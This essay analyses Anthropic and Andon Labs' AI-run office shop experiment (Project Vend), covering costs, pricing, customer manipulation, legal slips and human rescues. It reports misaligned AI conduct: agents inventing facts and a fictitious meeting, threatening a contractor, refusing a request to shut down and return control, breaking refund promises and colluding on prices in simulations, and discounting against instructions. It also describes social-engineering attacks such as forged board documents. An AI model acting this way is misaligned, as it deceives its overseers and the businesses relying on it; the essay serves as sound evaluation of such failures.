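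Operators' margins are so thin that any one of the missing costcould cancel them. According to VendingMarketWatch's reports on NAMA's surveys, profit fell from a high single-digit percentage of sales in the late 1990s to between 0.5% and 2.4% from 2008 to 2010. At 2%, an operator would keep $53 of the shop's $2,649 in sales, or about two hours of labour at the assumed rate. Theft at the micro-market average would cost twice as much. These profit figures are old and mostly cover larger firms, but VendingMarketWatch still described margins as thin in its survey for 2024.

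Two vending machines that a Milwaukee YouTuber put in a school's teachers' lounge are a closer match in size. Supercar Blondie's *Milwaukee man who invested almost $7,000 installing two vending machines* repeats his own figures for a year: $7,160.50 in sales, a 25% commission to the school, about $2,500 spent on stock, and $2,870.37 left over. The remainder doesn't account for his time or the $6,996 he spent on setup. With the setup cost spread over five years, about $1,470 a year remains, which would pay for just over an hour of work a week at $25 an hour.

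By this standard the office shop sold a lot. It took in $2,649 in part of a quarter, while the two school machines averaged roughly $1,790 in a full one. However, the shop also sold much more expensive things than crisps. People who run small machines often leave out their own labour when they talk about profit. Anthropic's figures may be no more flattering than theirs, but figures that leave out labour are a poor guide to whether a business could pay for itself.

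### What a shop this small can't test

The shop was so small that one large order could decide whether it made a profit. If half of the $408.75 in revenue on the best day Anthropic has published had been profit, selling a single box of cubes at a $200 loss would have wiped out nearly all of it.

This also limits what a run of good weeks can show. Suppose a shop earns $40 in an ordinary week, but in one week in ten, on average, its agent makes a bulk purchase that loses $500. The shop would lose an average of $14 a week (0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $500 = −$14), yet it would have a 31% chance (0.9¹¹) of eleven good weeks in a row. The real shop's profitable run had lasted about that long when Anthropic reported it. The example is invented, and nothing suggests that the real shop had such a fault, but ruling one out would take a longer record or one with many more transactions.

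Some parts of the job barely arise at this size:

- **Purchasing terms.** Manufacturers pay vending companies rebates for buying in volume and for giving their products space in the machines. Humphrey describes an operator who gave up the rebates, bought only what sold and took over $10,000 a week on every snack and drinks route. With one fridge and a small storeroom, Claudius never faced that choice.
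- **Cash flow.** Claudius did run short of money in the first phase, when it was telling customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. That is a different problem from owing suppliers for a warehouse of goods that haven't sold yet. In the second phase, customers who paid in advance were in effect financing the stock.
- **Forecasting.** A shop that takes orders on Slack and collects the money first doesn't have to guess what people will buy. The guesswork was confined to the ordinary snacks and drinks, where a mistake cost a few dollars, as with the mouldering bag of potatoes that Lewis-Kraus saw in the fridge.
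- **Routes.** Commercial operators save on labour and fuel by grouping machines so that one driver can serve many of them. With four machines in three cities, there was nothing to group.

Humphrey's operator took in more revenue on one route in a week and a half than Seymour Cash hoped to take in over a quarter. An agent that ran the lunchroom shop well might also run such a route well, but the shop's accounts wouldn't be good evidence that it could.

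### No human ran the same fridge

Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than one would expect of a human manager, and Petersson later told Lichtenberg that humans could hardly do much better. Both were comparing the agent with an imagined person. Nobody has published results for a human who ran the same fridge with the same customers, budget and free help.

The missing comparison matters because a person might have made a profit with little effort. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* asked in 2025 how hard it is to run a vending machine, Backlund answered that "any adult could do it". He added that a simple program could manage the basics by checking what sells and automatically emailing reorders. In his view, the skill lies in doing it very well over a long period. He also said Andon Labs chose vending partly because a machine in a good location gets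 customers even under bad management. By his account, then, some of the shop's revenue is due to its location in the lunchroom.

Anthropic could have cheaply compared Claudius with a human shopkeeper. Once it had two machines in San Francisco, it could have assigned one to each, swapped them every few weeks and charged both for labour at the same rate. Customers would have moved between the machines, making the result slightly less clear. Anthropic could also have tested Backlund's simple program this way. If the program had earned about as much as Claudius on everyday snacks, any advantage from using Claudius would have to come from special orders and merchandise.

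Comparing the shop's later profits with its earlier ones does not show what caused the rise, because the model, the tools, the range of goods and the customers' eagerness to haggle all changed over the same months.

The newsroom comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the same journalists dealt with both versions of the shop. The first ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced it with one that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had a CEO agent. The second version held its prices for a while but then also gave everything away. The journalists had a week's practice by then, so it faced a harder test. Still, the changes that accompanied steady profits in Anthropic's offices didn't produce them in the newsroom.

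### What the margins on single products are worth

None of this makes the shop's figures useless. The margin on each product remains informative about how well the agent sets prices, even if someone else pays the overheads. A shop's profit on a product is

(p − c) × q(p) − F

where p is the price, c the cost of one more unit, q(p) the number sold at that price and F the fixed costs such as rent. Since F is the same whatever the price, the price that earns the most is the same whether the shop pays rent or not. An agent that sells below cost in a free lunchroom is making a mistake that would also be a mistake in a rented shop. Becker (2025), in *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, judged the first phase for the vending trade on roughly this basis. She concluded that Claudius had failed as an operator because it sold at a loss, gave excessive discounts, passed up profitable offers and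 mismanaged its stock, and free rent excuses none of those.

The second phase did better by the same measure, though not on every product. Stress balls with Anthropic's logo were the most popular custom product and had a margin above 40%, according to The Decoder, while hats with the shop's own name lost about 50%. Anthropic admitted it didn't quite know why the hats were so cheap. It also joked that the shop was expanding abroad before it could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

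The formula helps only if c is right, and c should include some of the unreported costs. Payment fees, theft and shelving time all rise with the number of items sold. On a $3 can, a 3% payment fee, a 4% loss to theft and one minute of labour at $25 an hour come to about 63 cents, or 21% of the price. That would turn a 15% margin into a loss, though a 40% margin would still leave a profit. Refunds pose a similar problem because Anthropic doesn't say whether it subtracted them before calculating the margins.

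A product can also have a good margin at a price other than the one that would earn the most. To find that price, a shopkeeper has to try several and see how sales respond. In its first month, Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put a citrus fruit up from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius could raise prices at any time, but a commercial operator often needs the host's permission, and Humphrey advises bringing copies of the suppliers' letters to prove that costs have gone up.

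## What office customers show about demand and manipulation

How much we can learn from the shop's pricing record depends on who its customers were. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2025 that its employees were "not entirely typical customers", and Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius's customers came from a very narrow group. They offered to overpay, haggled over small sums and ordered things that few shops sell. Their dealings with Claudius are good evidence about some commercial skills but almost none about others.

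### Irn-Bru, Coke Zero and the staff discount

An employee offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which costs $15 online. The employee may have been joking, but Claudius should still have taken the offer seriously. It failed to compare the offer with the cost, which is a basic part of pricing. If the shop had ordered the drink and the customer had backed out, the shop would have lost at most $15 plus delivery, so ordering made sense if the chance of payment was above roughly 15%. Asking for the money in advance through Venmo would have removed even that risk.

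The case shows little about winning or keeping customers. The employee already knew the shop and offered the price without being asked. Someone who pays $100 and then sees the same drink online for $15 may not come back. A shop that sold that person a six-pack every month for $25 would have made more profit by the ninth month than from the single $100 sale. The online retailer was a competitor to some extent, but this customer chose to ignore its price, which most customers of a street shop would not do.

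The closest thing the shop had to a competitor was the free staff fridge. A customer told Claudius it was foolish to sell Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a fridge that had it for free, but Claudius continued to do so. A competent shopkeeper would have dropped the drink, or at least checked whether anyone was buying it. A few people may have paid when the fridge ran out, in which case stocking some cans was harmless, but Anthropic gave no sales figure. No shop can undercut free drinks, and these stayed free whatever Claudius charged. A rival across the road charging $2.50 would be a harder problem, because the agent would have to judge whether matching the price would start a price war and how many customers would cross the road to save 50 cents.

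Claudius misjudged who its customers were when it gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them asked why, when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". A group discount, such as cheaper cinema tickets for students, works when the group is more sensitive to price than other customers, who pay in full. If the 99% figure was right, the average customer paid about 75% of the list price (0.99 × 75% + 0.01 × 100%), so the discount was simply a price cut. On an item that cost the shop 60% of its list price, the cut would reduce the margin from 40% of the list price to about 15%, and the shop would have to sell about 2.6 times as many to earn the same profit.

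Claudius called the objection to its discounts "an excellent point" but resumed them within days, which is evidence of poor memory as well as poor pricing. Shops also use discounts to win customers from competitors or bring back those who have stopped coming. Claudius's customers had nowhere else to buy in the lunchroom, so even a well-judged discount there would have been weak evidence that an agent can do either.

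### Tungsten cubes and stress balls

Tungsten is so dense that even a small cube is surprisingly heavy, which is most of its appeal. As orders for cubes multiplied, Claudius began to describe a category of "specialty metal items". Noticing the trend was good shopkeeping, but it was a mistake to quote prices without first looking up the cost. Anthropic thought the cubes could have carried a high margin, so the shop would very likely have made money on them if Claudius had done a short search first.

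The craze is a poor guide to demand elsewhere. Colleagues saw one another's orders on Slack, and owning a cube meant being in on the joke. A shop on the street can't assume its customers know one another, and if it stocks up on a fad, it has to guess when the fad will end.

Branded stress balls, the best-selling custom product of the second phase, carried Anthropic's logo, so the host company had created the demand and no other seller competed for it. Their margin of more than 40% shows that the merchandise agent could source and price a made-to-order product, but not that it could persuade another company to place an order. Other companies do buy branded merchandise, though. One of the Latent Space hosts, who said he orders it for a living, told Petersson and Backlund that their list of popular products was useful to him. An agent that can source and price these products might do better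 as a supplier to offices than as a corner shop.

### How much of the demand was ordinary

Backlund told Latent Space that he and Petersson had imagined an agent that would study which snacks sold, reorder the popular ones and try new ones. They hadn't designed the shop for special orders, but those brought nearly all the engagement, and Andon Labs later built a version with drawers to hold them. The office shop therefore tested the work of a personal buyer, who is told what customers want, more than that of a vending operator, who has to infer it from sales.

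According to Petersson, one of the machine's early selling points to AI companies was that it encouraged their researchers to chat with their own models and gave them a sense of how the models behaved in unusual situations. Some customers therefore came for the conversation and bought things as part of it. That demand may disappear once the novelty wears off, and it may never appear among customers who don't build language models.

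The published totals don't show whether customers bought out of novelty or habit. The machines Andon Labs ran had sold about $28 of goods per user by late August 2025. That average could come from 500 people each buying a few snacks, or from a few people buying metal cubes while many bought nothing. Monthly figures for repeat food and drink purchases at each site, starting from its opening, would be far more useful. If those purchases held steady while special orders declined, the shop would have found ordinary demand, at least among captive customers.

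Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine was doing so well it had become "a bit boring". That is mildly encouraging, because a shop that still sells once people have stopped finding it funny is meeting some ordinary need. But he was describing the agent's performance, and gave no sales figures.

### Customers who were trying to break it

These customers also made the shop harder to run. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that people at most sites tried to fool the agent several times a day. The company welcomed this as free safety testing but admitted that it might "sacrifice some realism". It said it might move to less hostile settings if models became aware of how unusual their situation was.

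The most spectacular results of this pressure overstate the damage. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. One customer received almost $49,000 in store credit. The agent later estimated the cost of the Happy Hour orders at about $493,345, against revenue of $40, and cancelled orders after asking Andon Labs for guidance. The shop had no Cybertruck to deliver and far less than $49,000 worth of goods. Customers could make absurd requests because nobody expected the shop to fulfill them, whereas a real thief would have asked for something it could hand over.

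The agent's judgement was still terrible, and Andon Labs was right that no human would have made that mistake. The episode is strong evidence that this model couldn't tell a plausible deal from an impossible one, but weak evidence of how much money a similar agent would lose to the public.

Over time, Anthropic's employees lost interest in haggling. Anthropic said this helped in the second phase, but added that its staff had largely moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and others got Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. When Claudius held a vote on a name for the CEO agent, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim to be voting on behalf of many colleagues. An emoji costs a shop nothing, so a switch from haggling to pranks like that would raise profits even if the agent were just as easy to manipulate as before.

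In the earlier invented example of testers and ordinary buyers, if the share of requests from testers fell from 60% to 20%, the overall loss rate would fall from 32% to 14% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%), even though the agent had not improved. Nobody has published the real shares. Anthropic could estimate them by having people label a sample of Slack requests from each month, without telling them which model answered.

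### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

Anthropic looked for new testers because testing by its own staff had slowed. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) reports that the company lent a machine to Joanna Stern, the Wall Street Journal's technology columnist, and her colleagues. The three-week trial began in mid-November 2025 and covered both versions of the shop. Anthropic described it as a chance to test Claudius in an adversarial environment that the company didn't control.

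Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000. A human approved its orders at first, and later it could spend up to $80 at a time on its own. It initially insisted that it would never order a PlayStation 5. Then the organisers opened the Slack channel to some 70 journalists. After about 140 messages, one reporter persuaded it to give everything away for two hours. Another employee convinced it that charging for goods broke company rules, and prices went to zero. It went on to order the PlayStation, wine and a live fish.

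The CEO agent stopped the giveaway. The reporter who had started it then presented forged documents that appeared to come from the company's board, and after some resistance the CEO agent also gave in.

*AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) repeats Stern's figure of more than $1,000 in the red but also calls it the amount lost, which may be different. If the shop started with $1,000 and ended $1,000 below zero, it lost about $2,000, whereas a total loss of $1,000 would have left it with roughly nothing. Some of the loss was probably a cost of running the experiment. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so a human presumably approved that order, which a manager trying to protect the business would have refused.

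Claudius may have held firm early on partly because few people were talking to it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of finding an argument that makes the agent drop its prices to zero. If customers share one chat channel, a single success lowers the price for everyone. The chance that at least one person succeeds is about 10% with five people in the channel and 76% with 70 (1 − 0.98⁷⁰). An agent can therefore look robust in a small pilot and fail soon after a wider launch, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

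Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind Project Vend, still called the result "enormous progress", Wilkins reported. But WBUR advised anyone who didn't want to lose a lot of money not to rush to hire an AI for their vending machine. Most of what the journalists did would not have worked on a vending machine with fixed prices and no chat channel, so WBUR's advice applies more to a shop that negotiates than to a vending machine.

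The second version collapsed when its customers were journalists who were still keen to manipulate it. This would fit with its profits in Anthropic's offices having depended partly on staff growing tired of trying, although the journalists may also have been more persistent than the staff ever were.

### The Fortune trial

The next outside test went better in one respect, because the agent resisted manipulation. Before Fortune's conference in Arizona in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's journalists gave a buying task to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* describes Andon Labs' technology as running on Claude. According to Lichtenberg, the staff immediately tried to break the agent. It turned down requests for guns, marijuana and edible insects. One editor then used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune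 staff, to make a request look official. Vendo rejected that request too.

The forged board documents in New York and the Arizona letter about six months later were used to make different kinds of request, so comparing them doesn't show that agents had learned to spot a fake. The New York documents instructed an agent to stop charging, which language models have no special reason to refuse. The Arizona letter seems to have been used to request something illegal, since Petersson said he was relieved it wasn't so easy to get illegal goods from an AI. Models had been refusing such requests all along. Even the first Claudius, which gave away a tungsten cube, turned down orders for sensitive items.

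Refusals alone are a poor measure of judgement, since an agent that refused every odd request would pass. Lichtenberg notes that marijuana is legal in Arizona, and edible insects are a legal if unusual snack. The request for Irn-Bru at $100 was also odd, but the right answer was yes. A fair test would mix genuine but strange orders with fraudulent ones and count wrong refusals as well as wrong acceptances.

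Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut down and hand control back to a human. The agent should refuse that request from a customer but obey it from an owner, so it needs a reliable way to tell them apart.

Vendo lost orders and made false purchase records because many requests came in at once, not because anyone deceived it. A busy shop can have the same problem with honest customers, so of the Fortune trial's results, the lost orders apply most directly to a real business. The trial did not test winning customers or matching a rival's price, because Vendo was buying for guests rather than selling to them.

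### Did helpfulness training make the agent soft?

In June 2025 Anthropic speculated that Claude gave in so easily because the company had trained it to be a helpful assistant. By December it suspected that this training caused many of the shop's problems, and wrote that the models made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

Andon Labs found that all its agents, including those that ran on OpenAI models, were very sycophantic: they flattered customers and went along with them. Some gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. When agents invented things, they nearly always did so to please someone. One made up a four-person pricing team for a customer who was worried about fairness. The sycophancy therefore appeared in models from more than one company, all of which had been trained as assistants.

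Andon Labs prompted the CEO agent as strongly as it could to put profit first, and the agent started out strict. But when Claudius described a customer's difficult situation, both agents would gradually become more lenient over a long exchange. Petersson tentatively suggested to Latent Space that as the agents' own messages filled the context window, they reverted to their underlying behaviour as helpful assistants.

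But eagerness to please doesn't explain the best-known mistakes. Claudius didn't order the Irn-Bru at once or stop selling Coke Zero when a customer complained, as a shopkeeper who only wanted to please would have. The losses on cubes came from unchecked prices. At one site, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and got the agent to agree to sell laptops for $5 each, partly because the software showed the agent only people's names. Andon Labs classified the incident as a failure of the surrounding software.

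Newer models complicate the explanation further. Petersson said that models with more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes) behave less like assistants. Backlund added that Claudius, by then on a newer Sonnet model, had become better at avoiding prices that were too low. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that in Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. These models were also trained as assistants, so if that training made Claudius soft, its effect is not permanent, and instructions that stress profit can apparently outweigh it.

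The explanation I find, on balance, most consistent with the record is narrower than Anthropic's.

Assistant training seems to have left the models inclined to treat whatever the person they are talking to wants as the task. In a simulation, the most prominent request is the instruction to make money, while in an office it comes from a colleague who has already sent a hundred Slack messages. Replaying the newsroom's messages to several models, with and without regular reminders about profit, would show how much of the tendency to give in to customers comes from the model and how much from the setting.

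### Whether a public business would face the same pressure

Testing an agent in an office makes it look easier to manipulate than it would be in an ordinary shop. There were many testers, many of them built language models for a living, and the organisers wanted them to succeed. They had nothing to lose by trying, and it was fun. Most people who walk into a shop want to pay and leave, so how often an office agent gave in doesn't predict how often a street shop's agent would.

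The argument on the other side is that fraudsters choose their targets. Someone who steals for money will try a trick if

s × g > c

where s is the chance that it works, g the value of the goods and c the cost of the attempt in time and risk. Suppose an attempt costs $10 of effort and could yield $200 of goods. It is worth making only if it works more than 5% of the time. An agent that falls for the trick 2% of the time isn't worth the bother, whereas one that falls for it 20% of the time will attract everyone who hears about it. A public business with a weak agent could then face more serious fraud than the office ever did, even though its typical customer is honest.

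AI also makes manipulation easier to attempt. At a minute each, the newsroom reporter's 140 messages would take more than two hours to write, which is a long time to spend on getting free crisps. A fraudster could have a language model write them, much as the Fortune editor had Claude write the forged letter.

The most important figure for a public business is the share of attempts to manipulate its agents that succeed. Andon Labs reported how often people tried to fool its agents and described some of the successes, but it gave no success rate. We can therefore tell from the office record that a weakness exists, but not whether it is large enough to attract thieves.

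The second reading is the more persuasive one for false claims of authority, because a forged instruction works the same way on a public shop as on an office shop, and both have goods worth stealing. It is less persuasive for haggling, because a shop can fix its prices at the till and give the agent no power to change them for one customer, so the agent's skill at arguing no longer matters. The owner would lose flexibility, since the special orders that made the office shop popular all began with a customer asking for something in a chat.

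## Suppliers, law and rescues behind the shop

People protected Claudius's shop by stepping in when its agents went wrong. In December 2025 Anthropic wrote that the agents needed human help with physical work, such as stacking shelves, and with getting out of difficult situations with customers. A rescue is a human action that stops or reverses an agent's decision before the business bears the cost. Anthropic describes several rescues but doesn't count them or estimate what they saved.

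### Who did the buying

In the first phase, Andon Labs posed as Claudius's wholesaler. It had also built the shop and wanted the experiment to continue. A real wholesaler can ignore a new customer who wants ten cans, insist on a minimum order or send the wrong goods. Anthropic reports no such problems.

In the second phase people still made the purchases, because Anthropic wanted the agent to check with a human before buying anything.

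| Procurement skill | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a product and someone who sells it | Tested | Tested |
| Checking cost and delivery time before quoting a price | Tested, often failed | Tested, with prompts that required the check |
| Deciding when to reorder and how much | Tested on one fridge | Tested on a few fridges |
| Winning a trade account, credit or better terms | Not tested | No evidence |
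| Dealing with late, wrong or missing deliveries | No evidence | No evidence |
| Controlling its own spending | Partly: people did the buying, but the loss-making metal cubes got through | Unclear: a person checked each purchase |

The last row matters most for the shop's later profits. An outsider can't tell from the accounts whether the person reviewing purchases approved everything or refused the bad ones. If an agent proposes 50 purchases in a month, four of them foolish, and the reviewer stops three of those four, the accounts show one bad purchase in 47, or about 2%, although the agent's own rate was 8%. The cubes suggest that nobody screened orders for business sense in the first phase. It is unknown whether anyone did later. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many purchases the reviewer refused or changed.

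The office shop is decent evidence that a model can find goods and, with the right prompts, price them, but it gives almost no evidence about whether it can keep a supplier.

### The onion contract

Anthropic reports that a product engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Seymour Cash, the CEO agent, responded enthusiastically and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay him the difference, and if they cost less, he would pay the shop. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and the agent cancelled the plan.

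It is unclear whether this obscure law would have applied to the deal, though Anthropic presents it as a narrow escape. The text of the Act, in the U.S. Code's *Violations, prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts* (2024), forbids onion contracts for future delivery "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning a commodity exchange, with a fine of up to $5,000. A deal made on Slack isn't on an exchange. The law firm Cadwalader's *Are Payment Stablecoins Like Onions?* (2025) explains that Congress passed the Act after a large manipulation of the onion market in 1955, and that an ordinary sale with later delivery doesn't count as a futures contract.

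If the engineer wanted onions delivered in January at a fixed price, his request was therefore probably lawful. The CEO agent turned it into a bet on the price of onions, with no delivery. That version may have broken a different rule, since Cadwalader also notes that members of the public can trade derivatives only on a registered exchange. However, the memo is about digital currencies and doesn't cover a private deal over $260 of onions.

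The contract was bad business whatever its legal status. The agreed price of $0.65 was the midpoint of one supplier's range of $0.50 to $0.80. At the top of that range the shop would have owed the engineer $60, and at double the agreed price it would have owed $260. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, although the CEO agent had elsewhere forbidden any price below a 50% margin. The draft also didn't specify whose January price would count, so the engineer could have bought his onions at an expensive grocer and billed the shop for the difference. The employee who raised the law saved the shop from these risks, so nobody learned whether either agent would have noticed the commercial problem.

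When the agent gave in, it apologised for its "initial overreach", and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it looked up the Act. An agent that drops a deal because a colleague mentions a statute might also drop a profitable one because a customer made up a law.

### A security guard at $10 an hour

The second legal mistake is harder to excuse. An employee told Claudius that several people had taken items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it could not know who they were. It then asked the employee to become its security officer, starting with an offer of $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway.

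California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour in 2025 (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour*, 2025). If a city sets a higher rate, that rate applies (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $17.40 per hour*, 2026). San Francisco's rate was $19.18 until July 2026, when it rose to $19.61 (Bloomberg Tax, *San Francisco Announces 2026 Minimum Wage Increases*, 2026).

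At $10 an hour, a guard who worked ten hours a week for half a year would have earned $1,690 less than the state minimum wage requires and about $2,390 less than San Francisco's requires. The San Francisco shortfall is close to the $2,649 in revenue that the shop had made in its third quarter when the CEO agent reported on it. The employer could owe penalties and damages on top of the back wages.

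Few shopkeepers have heard of the Onion Futures Act, and an ordinary snack shop may never get a request for an onion contract, but every employer has to know the minimum wage. The model could very probably have given the figure if asked, so the likelier fault is that Claudius made a job offer without checking which rules applied. Nobody took the job, so there is no evidence from the office of how Claudius would have managed an employee, as Luna later had to.

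### What a vending operator in California has to do

Both legal mistakes came out of odd conversations with staff. The routine legal work of a small food business doesn't appear in either of Anthropic's reports.

For sales tax, a vending operator generally needs a seller's permit from the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA), and one permit covers any number of machines. CDTFA's *Publication 118, Vending Machine Food Sales* (2023) defines the operator as the person who stocks the machine and collects its money. Goods that a customer can reach before paying don't count as vending machine sales. The office shop was an open fridge with an iPad beside it, so under that definition it was an ordinary retailer, regardless of what its instructions called it.

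The permit holder must also report sales, pay the tax, use resale certificates correctly and tell the state when the business changes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California CDTFA Publishes Guide on Seller’s Permit for Businesses* (2026). CDTFA's *Tax Guide for New Permit and License Holders* says the holder must keep records for at least four years, and longer if an audit is under way. A language model might do this routine work with fixed dates well, but the work depends on accurate records kept over years, and in its first month Claudius sometimes made up facts about its own business.

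Under the California Retail Food Code (2026), a vending machine is a food facility unless it sells only shelf-stable snacks and drinks. A food facility can't open without a permit, which is valid only for a particular person, location and type of food sale. The San Francisco Municipal Code also requires operators whose machines sell perishable food to put a numbered decal on each machine and send inspection reports to the health department every quarter. An inspector can seal a machine that is dirty or has no decal.

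The office shop is closer to a micro market. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *About Micro Markets* describes these as serving a known group of employees at their workplace, which fits the lunchroom fridge. San Bernardino County Public Health's *Micro Markets* (2017) sets out what opening one involved in that county:

- The operator submits a floor plan, an equipment list and a plan for monitoring temperatures, and pays $984. The review can take 20 working days.
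- Fridges with perishable food must lock themselves if they stay above 41°F for more than 30 minutes.
- An inspector visits before any food goes in, and again every year.
- The annual permit costs $268.

These are one county's rules and the fees are old, but they give an idea of scale. The two fees total $1,252, roughly the gross profit on $2,500 of sales at a 50% margin.

A very small shop may escape most of this. San Bernardino County's *Permit Exemption* waives the health permit for operations of 25 square feet or less that sell only whole raw produce or packaged food that doesn't need refrigeration. A fridge of soft drinks with crisps on top would probably qualify there, but the shop would need a permit once it added sandwiches. An agent that takes requests on Slack can therefore change its legal duties by accepting one, and a competent manager has to notice when that happens. Anthropic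 doesn't report whether its fridge needed a permit or who would have applied for one. Andon Labs' café in Stockholm later had to deal with similar paperwork.

### The vote that elected a CEO

The vote on a name for the CEO agent also ended in a rescue. Claudius believed an employee who claimed to speak for many colleagues. The employee was backing "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a staff member called Mihir, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius then seems to have confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was the actual CEO. The people overseeing the project took control back and gave it to Seymour Cash, as they had planned.

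This rescue settled who would make all the later decisions, whereas most rescues stop only one. Mihir might have done nothing with the post or ordered free snacks for everyone, but the reversal means that nobody found out. The rescue was reasonable, since any owner, human or not, would have stepped in at that point. It still shows that the agent couldn't be trusted to decide who was in charge. In an independent company, a manager who announces a new chief executive because of a joke could give a stranger access to the company's bank account and contracts.

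### The invented payment account

Anthropic doesn't report how long Claudius directed customers to a Venmo account it had made up, who noticed, or whether anyone lost money.

Such a mistake was easier to catch and fix in the office than in an ordinary shop. A customer whose payment failed could tell Claudius on Slack, where colleagues and Andon Labs would see the message, and the customer would still be in the building the next day. A passer-by would more likely put the goods back and leave, and the shop's records would show only low sales. If the invented account had been real, a stranger would have received the money. An agent can catch such an error itself by checking its balance against expected sales every evening, but nothing in Anthropic's write-up indicates that Claudius did.

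### The day Claudius claimed to be human

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real Andon Labs employee told it so, it replied irritably and threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person during a visit to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons.

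On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius grew alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Later it noticed the date. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

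Anthropic allows that the artificial setup might have contributed to Claudius's false belief about itself. It conceded that parts of the setup were "somewhat deceptive" and that Claudius had discovered some of them, such as that it was talking to people through Slack when its instructions described email. The wholesaler was also fictional. An agent whose instructions don't match what it observes may explain the mismatch by forming a false belief about itself. The instructions also gave Claudius a name, a "home office" and a business to own, much as they would a person.

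There are good reasons to doubt that the deceptions explain the episode. The same instructions told Claudius plainly that it was a digital agent. The deceptions were also present all month, while the episode lasted about a day, so they can't explain its timing on their own. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered it. It connected the episode with the general unpredictability of models that work through very long histories, which would also affect a setup without deceptions.

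Researchers could test the two explanations by replaying the shop's history up to 31 March many times, half with the original instructions and half with accurate ones. If the false claims appeared equally often in both halves, the deception would not be their cause. Until someone does this, the episode is weak evidence about how often agents in real shops would lose track of what they are. It's better evidence about how this agent recovered, which was by inventing a meeting. A manager who did the same would stop the symptom but leave a false explanation in the company's records.

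The setup also limited the harm. Claudius's email tool couldn't send real email, so its alarm was unlikely to reach anyone outside the experiment. An ordinary contractor might have dropped the account after receiving those threats, but Andon Labs was a partner in the research.

### Why rescues hide the rate of ruin

All these incidents bear on whether an agent could keep a business alive for a year. Suppose that each week it has a 2% chance of an error bad enough to close the business. Its chance of lasting 52 weeks is

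0.98⁵² ≈ 35%

The same agent has a 59% chance of surviving its first 26 weeks, so even a business that will probably fail within the year is quite likely to have a good first half.

A run of 26 weeks with no ruin and no rescues would rule out, at 95% confidence, only weekly risks above about 11%. If the weekly risk is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 10.9%. An agent with that risk would have about one chance in 400 of lasting a year. Lowering the limit to 2% would take 149 such weeks, or nearly three years.

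If their failures were independent, running more machines would speed this up, and four machines would need about 37 weeks. But four copies of Claudius provide less evidence than four independent tests. Anthropic warned that agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, and a trick that works on the New York fridge will probably work on the London one.

That was the favourable case, with no rescues. If an agent makes a ruinous error in a fraction e of weeks, and people catch a fraction r of those errors, the observed rate of ruin is

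e × (1 − r)

If an agent makes an error in 10% of weeks and its colleagues catch four out of five errors, the observed failure rate is 2%. An agent that errs in 2% of weeks with nobody checking its work has the same observed rate. If colleagues catch every error, the business survives however bad the agent is, so its survival can't be used to estimate the agent's error rate.

Logging rescues would recover much of the lost information. If people had twice saved a shop from ruin in 26 weeks, the agent's rate of ruin without help would be around 8% a week, and its chance of lasting a year alone would be under 2%.

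None of this is an estimate for Claudius. As far as Anthropic's reports show, no single rescue clearly saved the shop from closing. The onion contract would most likely have cost tens of dollars, although the maximum fine under the Act was five times what the first shop was worth at its start. Rescues can also make an agent look worse than it is, because people may stop a mistake it was about to catch. The CEO agent still meant to get exact quotes before setting the onion price, and it might have turned down the security job, but people intervened too early for anyone to know.

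### Advice and rescue

Human owners routinely pay accountants to file their returns, ask lawyers about contracts and hear from friends that an idea is stupid. It would be unfair to demand that an AI run a shop without such help. In the onion case, for example, most human shopkeepers would have needed a lawyer to tell them about the Act.

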